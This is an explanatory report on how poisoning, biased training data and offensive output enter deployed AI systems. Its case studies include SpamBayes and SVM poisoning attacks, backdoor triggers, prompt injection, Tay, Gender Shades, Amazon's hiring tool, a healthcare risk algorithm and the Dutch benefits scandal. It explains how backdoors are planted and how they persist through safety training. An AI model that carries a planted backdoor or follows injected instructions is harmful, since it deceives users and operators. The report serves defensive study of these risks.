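# Model Poisoning, Discriminatory Training Data and Offensive Outputs in Deployed AI Systems

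## How AI systems are built and where the three risks enter

Model poisoning, discriminatory training data and offensive outputs are three ways a deployed artificial intelligence (AI) system can harm people. Model poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a model through its training examples, its numerical parameters, or the updates that participants send when they train a model together. Training data are discriminatory when their sampling, labels or recorded decisions lead a model to treat groups of people differently without justification. An offensive output is content from a model that insults, degrades, threatens or sexualises people. Slurs and hate speech are the clearest examples.

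Of the three risks, poisoning and discriminatory data are causes, while offensive output is a visible result. The two causes lie inside the system, where customers cannot see them and, very often, neither can the company that runs it. Offensive output may come from poisoning, but also from abusive web text that nobody planted, from a user who set out to provoke it, or from the operator's own instructions. Poisoning is deliberate, whereas discriminatory data usually arise unintentionally, because the records reflect an unequal society or because some people were easier to collect data about than others. This difference matters in practice because an attacker, unlike a set of old records, adapts to defences. The categories can also overlap, since an attacker may poison a model specifically to make it discriminate or insult.

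### From web text to a customer chatbot

A hypothetical furniture retailer has a chatbot on its website to answer questions about orders, deliveries and refunds. Like many companies that use AI, it did not build most of the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide by the US standards agency NIST to attacks on AI, points out that different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application, and that a small number of general models support a wide range of products.

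Building an AI system begins with training data, the examples from which a model learns. For a language model, these are mostly text from the web. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve the predictions. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, more than any staff could read, to make the best use of its computing budget.

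All three risks can enter when developers collect training text from the web. An attacker can place text where a collector will find it, and ordinary web text already has stereotypes, gaps and abuse. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue for people who write safety standards, treat the difficulty of filtering large web collections as a single source of risk behind poisoning, backdoors and toxic data. They also note that stricter filtering can remove a good deal of useful text.

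A pretrained model only continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. As Vassilev and colleagues describe it, people first write ideal answers for the model to imitate. Other people then compare alternative answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which answer people prefer, and developers train the assistant with that prediction as its reward. These data sets are far smaller and of higher quality than the web collection, which makes them easier to inspect. But they still depend on many contributors. Any of them may be an attacker, and honest ones may share an unnoticed bias, such as hearing certain dialects as rude. Developers also use post-training to try to curb offensive output, but it does not reliably remove poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which planted behaviour persisted through additional safety training.

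The retailer now has to choose a model. It can rent access to one on the developer's servers, or it can download one whose weights are public, in which case it also depends on whoever uploaded that copy. Somebody who alters the weights before the download can poison the model without touching its training data. The retailer may then train the model further on transcripts of its own customer service. Suppose that its staff had for years granted refunds more readily to customers who wrote in fluent standard English. The model could learn to do the same, even though no transcript mentions where anybody comes from. Fluency would then be a proxy for national origin, meaning a feature that stands in for it, and the retailer would have introduced the discrimination itself through its own transcripts.

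The retailer then adds a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any customer speaks. It also connects the model to its order records and help pages, and perhaps to a guard model, a separate model that checks messages and answers and blocks some of them. Gipiškis and colleagues distinguish a model from a system that contains one, and give ChatGPT as an example of a system because it combines a language model with a content filter. The distinction matters when something goes wrong, because a model with sound weights can still insult customers if its system prompt tells it to be cheeky, and a good filter can hide a model's faults for a long time.

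A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. A customer who taunts a chatbot may get abuse back, but the next customer uses the same model. This changes if the operator trains on the conversations, as Microsoft did with Tay, a 2016 chatbot that learned from Twitter users while it talked to them. Anyone with an account can then add to the training data. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), IBM's catalogue of AI risks, describes a slower version called "improper retraining", in which undesirable output goes back into the training data without human vetting and the model then produces more of it.

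### Poison, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or changing training examples to alter a model's behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks that degrade a model for everybody, attacks that change its answers on a few chosen inputs, and attacks that plant a backdoor. In the broad sense, model poisoning includes all of these as well as direct tampering with weights or updates. NIST's glossary limits the term to attacks through control of the model itself and treats it as separate from data poisoning. Counts of model poisoning cases may therefore differ between works.

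A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a word, a pattern or a topic. To create one, an attacker gets examples into the training data that pair the trigger with the desired behaviour. Training reduces the model's error on these examples as it does on the rest, so the model learns the planted association alongside its proper task. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, and ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the trigger must be rare in normal use, because a common one would worsen the model's everyday performance and arouse suspicion. Using a topic as the trigger makes the backdoor somewhat easier to detect, but it also means that any customer who raises the topic will unknowingly activate it.

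Researchers usually report the strength of a backdoor as an attack success rate:

attack success rate = triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted ÷ all triggered inputs tested

If a poisoned chatbot gives the attacker's answer to 170 of 200 triggered messages, the attack success rate is 85 per cent. This figure means little on its own. If a clean model gives the same answer to 160 of those messages, the poison has had almost no effect. If the poisoned model also answered ordinary questions about delivery dates badly, the retailer would notice before launch. The rate is also measured with the poison already in the training data, so it cannot be used to estimate how often attacks succeed outside the laboratory.

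Malware packed in a model file looks like poisoning from the outside, but it is a different attack. Some file formats can carry program code next to the weights, and the code runs when somebody loads the file. It harms the computer, while the model may still answer normally. Scanners can look for such code, but a poisoned model may contain none, only weights that differ somewhat from those of a clean model, with no single weight at fault. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks but that finding poison requires new methods. The term is not used consistently, since their guide also describes suppliers poisoning models with malicious code.

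The other is prompt injection, in which someone gives a malicious instruction to a model that has not been poisoned. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is to work on in one stream of text. A customer can type the instruction, or an outsider can hide it in a document that the chatbot will look up, such as a product review. Removing the text stops the behaviour because the model's weights never changed. A backdoor in a poisoned model remains even if the retailer cleans every document and rewrites the system prompt. Some researchers call the planting of documents for a chatbot to retrieve "knowledge poisoning", a term that can cause confusion because these documents do not train the model.

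### Two classifications

Taxonomies of AI risk give the three a place among many others. The largest collection is the repository behind the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, with more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. It sorts them by subject, into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and separately by cause: whether a human or an AI brought the risk about, whether on purpose, and whether before or after deployment. IBM's Atlas sorts risks by where they originate, for example in the training data or in the output, and then by dimensions such as fairness. It also labels each risk "traditional", "amplified" or "specific", according to whether generative AI inherited it, made it worse or brought it in. The nearest entries are these:

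| Risk | MIT AI Risk Initiative | Bagehorn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoning | Security vulnerabilities and attacks (2.2) | Data poisoning: training data, traditional |
| Discriminatory training data | Unfair discrimination (1.1); unequal performance across groups (1.3) | Data bias: training data, amplified |
| Offensive output | Exposure to toxic content (1.2) | Toxic output: output, specific |

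The two schemes pair the risks differently. MIT groups risks by their effect on people, so it puts discrimination and toxic content in one domain and leaves poisoning among the security problems. IBM groups them by where the fault arises, so it puts poisoning beside biased data and keeps toxic output apart. Neither arrangement is wrong, but a safety team that uses only one could easily miss a connection. IBM also separates the causes of discrimination from its effects, listing data bias as a training-data risk and "output bias" and "decision bias" as separate output risks. It likewise lists toxic output separately from the deliberate use of a model to generate hateful content. The Atlas keeps growing, and *Mapping key risks in AI development* (Ríos, 2025) already listed a fifth category, for AI agents.

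Listing a risk in a taxonomy does not show that the harm has happened. Atlas entries include public examples where possible, but the example in IBM's *Data poisoning risk for AI* is a research experiment.

### What incident databases can establish

Many writers turn to incident databases for evidence of actual harm. The best known, the AI Incident Database, began in 2018 and was modeled on aviation accident records. Its editors collect press articles, legal allegations and other public documents and group them into incidents, which they describe as "alleged" harms or near misses in which an AI system played a part. An entry establishes that someone publicly reported such an event, and often who reacted and how. Several similar entries make it hard to argue that a type of failure is merely hypothetical.

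An automatic classifier sorted 988 entries in the AI Incident Database by the MIT scheme, placing 219 under discrimination and toxicity and 76 under privacy and security, which covers poisoning and all leaks of personal data. These counts don't establish that discrimination is about three times as common as security failure, because nobody knows how many people each system served or how many harms went unreported. The same classifier placed 958 incidents after deployment and 22 before it, but a poisoned model does its damage in use, and a report of that damage will rarely include when someone inserted the poisoned data. The 416 incidents classified as "intentional" are not a count of poisoning either. The largest domain in the collection is malicious use, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the vast majority of its cases concern fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

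Classifying incidents also introduces error. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently read the reports on ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of the harms was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents are too few to support firm conclusions. Some language models matched the humans' consistency, but that consistency was low. The scheme also allows only one risk domain per incident, so a chatbot that insults customers because somebody poisoned it would count as either a toxicity case or a security case, but not both.

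Incident records are weakest on cause. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by editors of the collection, acknowledges this. Public reports seldom describe the model or its data. Compulsory reporting would not fill every gap, because even the developer cannot recover some facts if the logs recorded too little or no longer exist. Saying that an AI system caused a harm means that the harm would not have happened without it, which may be impossible to check. Incidents are also hard to count. One translation system can fail thousands of people in the same way, and an editor must decide whether that is one incident or thousands. One taxonomy that the database hosts handles uncertainty about causes by marking each technical cause as "known" or "potential", a practice that more users of the data could adopt.

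Companies could supply much of the missing information, but mostly do not. The database invited developers and deployers to add their own accounts of incidents, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which analysed 962 entries, reports very few official responses. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) likewise found too little reporting by AI developers and users across 202 privacy and ethics incidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, the database's founder, McGregor (2026), blames liability, because a claimant's lawyers can demand a company's candid internal account of a harm in court. He thinks governments should begin with security incidents, for which they already have routines. According to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the non-profit MITRE has opened a site where companies can report model tampering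 and hostile data injections in confidence. This may well encourage victims of poisoning to come forward, but some of the best-documented cases could remain outside the public record.

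## Corrupted spam filters and the Tay chatbot, 2004–2016

Much of the early history of model poisoning is public because researchers poisoned models themselves and published the results, whereas companies may not disclose that their models were poisoned. The researchers usually targeted spam filters. Spam changes constantly, so a filter has to keep learning from incoming mail, much of which spammers write. Spammers can therefore supply the filter's training data without breaking into anything. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) extends this point to any classifier that updates during use or that engineers retrain on data collected during use, especially when people do not label the data.

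### How a word-counting filter learns

The filters of the time counted words. SpamBayes, a free program with more than 700,000 downloads, gave each word a score according to how often it had appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. The raw score, as Nelson, Barreno and colleagues set it out in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* in 2008, amounts to this:

spam score of a word = share of spam containing it ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

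SpamBayes gives each word a score from 0, for words seen only in legitimate mail, to 1, for words seen only in spam. It adjusts the scores of rarely seen words towards a preset value, since a handful of messages is weak evidence. It then combines the scores of the most informative words in a new message into an overall score between 0 and 1. By default, it classifies a message as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

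Suppose that a builder's mailbox holds 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and that the word "scaffolding" occurs in 20 of the legitimate messages and in no spam. Its raw score is 0. If a spammer sends 101 messages containing the word, the builder marks them as spam, and the filter retrains, the score rises to about 0.83. If those messages also contained a common word that had appeared in 1,000 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages, its score would rise only from 0.09 to 0.16. The attack does the most damage to the less common words that make a person's mail recognisable, even though every label in the training data is correct.

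Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) tested an early poisoning attack in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*. Using a public collection of 2,893 messages, they added 100 words to the body of each spam message, drawn at random from the 1,000 most common words in English. The filter still caught all the spam, but its precision (the share of messages labelled spam that really were spam) fell from 84.7 to 67.1 per cent. They doubted that the attack would work in practice, because all the biggest spammers would have to take part, and any who did not would get more of their own mail through. A filter already trained on years of clean mail would also change only slowly.

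In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) similarly concluded that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable". Several of the attacks he reviewed padded a spam message with innocent words to get that one message delivered, which is evasion and need not change the filter. He also devised a poisoning attack against a filter that automatically retrained on its own verdicts. The attack took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 out of 3,417 spam messages delivered.

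### One per cent of the mail

Nelson and colleagues made the attack far more practical by changing its aim. Their attacker wanted the filter to block so much legitimate mail that the victim would switch it off, letting all spam through. They also limited the attacker to writing the body of a message, not its headers, and assumed that the victim would always label his messages as spam.

In the simplest version, each attack message contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. A more effective version used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups, because these included the slang and misspellings found in real mail. When the attacker controlled about 1 per cent of a 10,000-message training set, the Usenet version caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail, enough that few people would keep using the filter.

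The 1 per cent figure counts messages, and the attack messages were enormous. The experiment therefore shows that a small number of messages can ruin a filter, but not that a small amount of text can. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that at 2 per cent, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together. An administrator who looked at message size would probably have noticed.

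A less noticeable attack targeted a single future message. A contractor who wanted to keep a rival's bid from a customer could send the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its staff. When the attacker guessed 30 per cent of the words in the target message, the filter changed its classification of 60 per cent of the 20 targets tested. The attack still required hundreds of messages, but it needed no dictionary, and the rest of the victim's mail arrived much as before.

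### Rejecting harmful examples

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. Before adding a new message to the training data, the system tests how it would affect the filter. It trains one small filter on 20 messages from the existing pool and another on the same 20 plus the new message, then compares their mistakes on 50 other messages. It repeats this with five random samples. If the new message makes the filter markedly worse on average, the system leaves it out.

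This worked perfectly against the dictionary attacks in a small preliminary test. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple cut-off separated the two. The idea appealed to people who worked on real filters. On the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason, a co-author of the 2004 experiment, suggested adopting it against the less targeted attacks, and Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he was already doing something like it by hand.

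The defence failed completely against the targeted attack. A message designed to block one future bid does not visibly worsen the filter's results on the 50 test messages, because the bid is not among them. The defence can detect only damage that shows up in its test data, a limitation that attackers later exploited with backdoors in neural networks. It also needs a pool of mail that is already clean and several rounds of training for every candidate message. That training takes little computation for a filter that counts words, but it would be impractical for each document in a language model's web collection.

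A second defence adjusted the cut-offs between legitimate, unsure and spam to fit the poisoned scores. The filter then never labelled legitimate mail as spam. But even when the attacker controlled only 1 per cent of the messages, it labelled nearly all spam as unsure, so the user would have had to do the sorting.

### A single added digit

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, tested whether poisoning also works on a widely used classifier that is more sophisticated than word counters, which simply add up evidence. A support vector machine treats every example as a point in space and looks for a boundary that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Only the points on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary, known as support vectors, determine where the boundary runs, so a single well-placed point can move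 it a long way.

The attacker faces an optimisation problem on two levels. On the inner level, the victim trains the machine as usual, on the original data plus the attacker's point, and obtains the best boundary for that mixture. On the outer level, the attacker chooses the point that makes this boundary perform as badly as possible on a separate set of examples. He can't solve the outer problem first, because every movement of his point changes the boundary that the victim will learn. In symbols, he looks for the point *x*_c that maximises

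L(*x*_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − *y*ₖ · *f*(*x*ₖ))

where *f* is the machine trained with *x*_c included, *x*ₖ is an example from the attacker's separate set, and *y*ₖ is its true label, +1 or −1. A term is zero when the machine classifies an example correctly with room to spare, and it grows as the example approaches the boundary and crosses to the wrong side. Biggio and colleagues began with a real example under a false label, calculated which small change would increase L fastest, made that change, updated the machine and repeated the process until L stopped rising. L can have many separate peaks, so the method finds a good attack point but not necessarily the best one.

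They tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using machines trained on 100 images each to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8 or 4 from 0. In the individual runs they present, adding one image raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. Adding a mislabelled digit without altering the image did considerably less harm. As the attack proceeded, the image came to look more like the digit named by its false label. The foot of a 7, for example, straightened until it resembled a 1.

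One image in 101 is again about 1 per cent of the training data, and this time the poisoned example was no larger than the others. But 100 images is a tiny training set, and the results varied a good deal between runs. The attacker also knew all the victim's training data, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic, though he might be able to use similar data of his own instead. A more serious limitation is that he had to choose the label, which a spammer cannot normally do because the recipient decides what counts as spam. It is also unclear how to turn an ideal point back into a real email, whereas for a digit each number is the brightness of a pixel. The experiment is best read as a worst case, which shows how fragile such a classifier can be but gives little evidence of how often anyone could exploit this.

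Evidence from outside the laboratory came later. Bursztein (2018), who led anti-abuse research at Google, describes in *Attacks against machine learning* at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", which gave them the control over labels that was only an assumption in the 2012 attack. Bursztein does not report how much spam got through as a result.

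### Tay

A chatbot that learns from conversation is vulnerable to its users in the same way, and its failures are public. Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Ingram (2016) reported in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* that the company said Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), Tay quickly gained more than 50,000 followers and sent over 96,000 tweets. Many of the tweets were racist, antisemitic or misogynist, and Microsoft withdrew Tay after about 16 hours.

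Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), published that Friday, apologised for the tweets and blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users who had exploited a vulnerability. Vanian's *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016) identifies the author as Peter Lee, the company's head of research. Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. An earlier press statement, quoted in DW's *A racist machine*, had also described a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Microsoft did not explain what the vulnerability was. On 30 March the company accidentally put Tay back online during testing, then withdrew it again after the chatbot tweeted about drugs and got stuck repeating one sentence.

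The evidence that Tay learned hatred from Twitter in a day is weaker than many accounts suggest. Tay would repeat a user's words on request, and a report by The Verge, reproduced by Zeus News, found that many of its nastiest tweets were copied this way. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* also describes users ordering it to repeat slurs word for word. Such repetition requires no learning, and in this respect the incident was closer to prompt injection than to poisoning.

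Other tweets are harder to explain. When somebody asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Tay might have learned this from users during the day. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* reports that Microsoft had built Tay on anonymised public data and text by professional comedians, and the public data could already have included Holocaust denial. The answer might also have been a stock reply that happened to fit the question badly.

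flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* argues that users never retrained Tay at all. On this account, Tay relied on hand-written rules from an open-source chatbot library, and poor testing left the repeating rule in place. That would explain the copied tweets very well, but the argument rests on Tay's visible behaviour, and Microsoft has not confirmed it. A later guide on the company's site, Microsoft's *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions*, takes the opposite view. It calls Tay an early example of data poisoning and says that the model used Twitter interactions to learn, although it too mentions the repeating function.

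Microsoft never published Tay's design, a record of what it trained on after launch, or a comparison of the model at the start and end of those 16 hours. Asking both versions the same questions would have largely settled whether Tay's training data was poisoned. Tay is a well-documented case of offensive output and coordinated abuse by users. It may also be a case of data poisoning, but nobody outside Microsoft can establish that.

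### Keeping users' data at a distance

The simplest precaution is to freeze a model's weights at launch and store the conversations separately, so that staff have time to review them before deciding which, if any, to train on. Freezing would not have stopped Tay from repeating slurs on request, and it only postpones poisoning if the stored data go into the next version unexamined. The attack on SpamBayes did not need live learning, because a filter retrained once a week would still learn from the poisoned emails at the end of the week. A spam filter also cannot stay frozen for long. Graham-Cumming recommended regular retraining because it restored filters that spammers had learned to evade.

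Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. He also recommends running the new classifier beside the old one on the same traffic to see how much their decisions differ, and releasing it only if it correctly handles a fixed set of known attacks and normal content. The limit on contributions is probably the easiest to get around, since Bursztein notes elsewhere in the article that spammers buy accounts in bulk to escape such restrictions. Testing against a fixed set, like Reject On Negative Impact, misses damage to anything outside the set.

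Microsoft's guidance also changed. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) tells the company's engineers to assume that their training data are already poisoned. In a design review, they should ask whether the product trains on user-supplied data, what trolling would look like and how they would detect it. They should also know whether they could isolate bad data, retrain the affected models or return to an earlier version. Going back only helps if they know which version predates the poisoning, so the paper also asks whether they could trace a problem to the point at which it entered the data set.

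## Decision systems trained on unequal records, 2016–2021

Between 2016 and 2021, researchers, reporters and regulators documented how unequal training records affect software that sorts people for jobs, medical care, benefit checks or police attention. An engineer who discovers poisoned training data can look for a version of the model from before the attack, but this is rarely possible with discriminatory data because the records were unequal from the start.

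Five problems with data can make a model discriminate. The sample may contain too few people from some groups. The labels, which are the answers the model learns from, may record past prejudice. The developer may choose a poor target, which is the quantity the model predicts. A feature may be a proxy for a protected trait such as nationality. And the system's own decisions may determine what data it collects next. Many real systems have several of these problems.

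### Faces missing from the sample

Training reduces a model's average error, and a small group contributes little to that average. A model can therefore do well in training while remaining poor at recognising people from groups that rarely appear in its training data.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products that label a photographed face as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They first examined the collections of faces that researchers used to test such software. In IJB-A, a US government collection intended to be geographically diverse, 79.6 per cent of the people had lighter skin, and only 4.4 per cent were darker-skinned women. In Adience, another collection, 86.2 per cent had lighter skin.

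Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker halves. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the new set. In April and May 2017 the products made these errors, in per cent:

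| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The overall error rate depends heavily on who is in the test set. If IBM's product had kept its error rate for each group but been tested on IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error rate would have been about 5 per cent instead of 12.1. A company that trained and tested on similarly skewed collections could easily have overlooked higher error rates for underrepresented groups.

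The European portraits were sharper than most of the African ones, which could have affected the results. Buolamwini and Gebru tested this by analysing only the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and covered a wide range of skin types. In that group, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women and none of the other people.

None of the companies disclosed its training data, so the link between a skewed sample and these errors is a plausible inference. Skin colour alone can't explain the results, since Face++ did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may also have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting gender. They were worried about police use of face recognition, but they measured a different task and left it to later work to test whether the same gaps appear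 when software identifies people. Their figures apply only to the products as they stood in spring 2017.

### Hiring by past example

A balanced sample does not help if the labels reflect prejudice. Suppose a company hired 30 of every 100 qualified men who applied and 15 of every 100 equally qualified women. A model trained to predict who got the job will make better predictions if it lowers an applicant's score for anything that suggests she is a woman. Deleting the applicant's sex from the file would still leave proxies for it, such as a women's sports team, a women's college or a style of writing more common among women. If the company tested the model against its past decisions, this bias would raise the model's measured accuracy.

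The best-known case is a tool that Amazon built to rate CVs. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that a team had worked on the tool since 2014 and that it gave applicants one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that its ratings for technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. According to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), the team had trained the tool on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, adds that the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and applicants from certain women's colleges.

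Amazon's recruiting tool is weaker evidence about prejudiced labels than its fame suggests. Dastin's account of it came from five unnamed people, and no outside researcher has tested the model. The account also leaves unclear what the labels were. The tool may have learned from managers' decisions, in which case it could have copied their prejudice. But if it simply looked for CVs like those the company already had, the shortage of women among past applicants could have produced the same bias against women, and the fault would lie in the sample.

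Bias was not necessarily the main reason Amazon gave up on its recruiting tool. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a reprint of the Reuters story, mentions that the technology was returning results almost at random when the company closed the project. The reporting is good evidence that Amazon accidentally built a discriminatory tool and noticed the bias, but it doesn't establish that any particular woman lost a job because of it.

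### Medical spending as a measure of illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the inputs, scores and target of a widely used commercial product, together with the medical records of the people it scored. Outside researchers seldom get such data. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

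The product did not use race, and its developers had no evident wish to disadvantage anyone. The bias arose from a series of reasonable decisions. The developers wanted to find the patients who most needed care. Because illness is hard to measure and insurers record every payment, they trained the model to predict a patient's medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims.

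A patient costs money only when somebody treats her. In these data, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, including transport, inflexible jobs, childcare, mistrust of doctors, and the way doctors treat Black patients. The model learned this difference in spending correctly, so it gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients. Around the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

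The model predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A check of its cost predictions would therefore have found almost nothing wrong, even though its scores were badly skewed as a measure of health. The choice of measure also matters in the dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.

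The study's most widely quoted finding is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of the patients automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This figure comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, one pair at a time, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They used illnesses recorded during the year the product was meant to predict, which no software could have known in advance. The 46.5 per cent therefore shows how large the disparity was, but a hospital should not expect to reach it by changing what the product predicts.

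The researchers also trained new models on different targets, which gives a better idea of how much the choice of target matters. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-scoring 3 per cent when the target was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7 per cent when it was active chronic conditions. The group chosen by the chronic-conditions model accounted for somewhat less of all spending than the group chosen by the total-cost model (12.1 per cent compared with 16.5), but for more of the chronic illness (14.8 per cent compared with 10.5).

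Human judgement corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who entered the programme, compared with the 18.3 per cent that random selection among patients with similar scores would have given.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. When the study appeared, the new target was still experimental, and they hoped to build it into a later version.

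The corrected target is also flawed, because it counts only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. If poor access to care also left more illness among Black patients undiagnosed, the study understates the problem. The study measured who got a high score but did not estimate how many people became sicker because they missed a place. Of the five cases, this one still shows the mechanism most clearly, because the researchers could observe every step from the insurance claim to the score.

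### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, in a scandal that brought down the government. Most of the parents were from low-income families, and Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) found that ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. It attributes the false accusations to racial profiling in the design of a risk model. Documents the government has since released confirm that the model discriminated, but suggest that it played a smaller part in the scandal than Amnesty described.

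The benefits office used the model from April 2013 to November 2019 to choose which new or changed claims for housing and childcare benefit its staff should check before payment. The state secretary for finance described it to parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Staff trained it on thousands of claims that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. For childcare benefit, its features included income, benefit debts, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, and the distance from home to the nursery. The model gave each claim a score from 0 to 1, and the average score was 0.05. Every month, officials checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for.

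One feature in the risk model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. A news report in the AI Incident Database lists dual nationality as a major risk indicator, but according to the state secretary, the model scored a person with Dutch and another nationality the same as someone with only Dutch nationality. The confusion is understandable, since the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million partly because the benefits office had unlawfully kept Dutch citizens' second nationalities on file. Using nationality in the risk model was a separate violation.

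Besides asking about nationality directly, which is open discrimination, the model used a proxy for it, the age of the applicant's citizen service number. People born in the country generally receive this number as babies, so an adult with a recent one has probably immigrated. According to the office's own documents, the feature was meant to show how long somebody had been in the Netherlands. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the state secretary acknowledged that it could be linked to nationality. The office had removed the nationality question from the childcare model in October 2018, but a model can recover some of the same information from the age of the number.

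The people whose claims the model selected were more likely than other recipients to be single, poor and without Dutch nationality. Some of this was predictable, because people on low incomes receive the largest benefits. The state secretary nevertheless accepted that bias might have contributed. No single feature could by itself put a claim in the highest-risk group, so it is difficult to establish whether nationality made the difference for any one family.

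Once the model had selected a claim, an official reviewed it without knowing the score or the reason for the check. Until the end of 2019, the office applied the law so strictly that an official could stop a family's childcare benefit and demand earlier payments back because a document was missing or the parents had not paid a small part of their own contribution. The office also lost documents that parents had sent. In some procedures it stopped the benefit when it sent a reminder, although the law required it to wait until the reminder's deadline had passed.

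The benefits office later investigated whether officials had treated people selected by the model more harshly than others. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) compared 1,200 claims selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign of harsher treatment. Officials had telephoned about 140 of the model-selected claims and 83 of the others. However, they were more likely to mark applicants for a manual check of every future claim if the model had selected them. In childcare benefit, they did this in 233 of 600 model-selected cases and 186 of 600 others.

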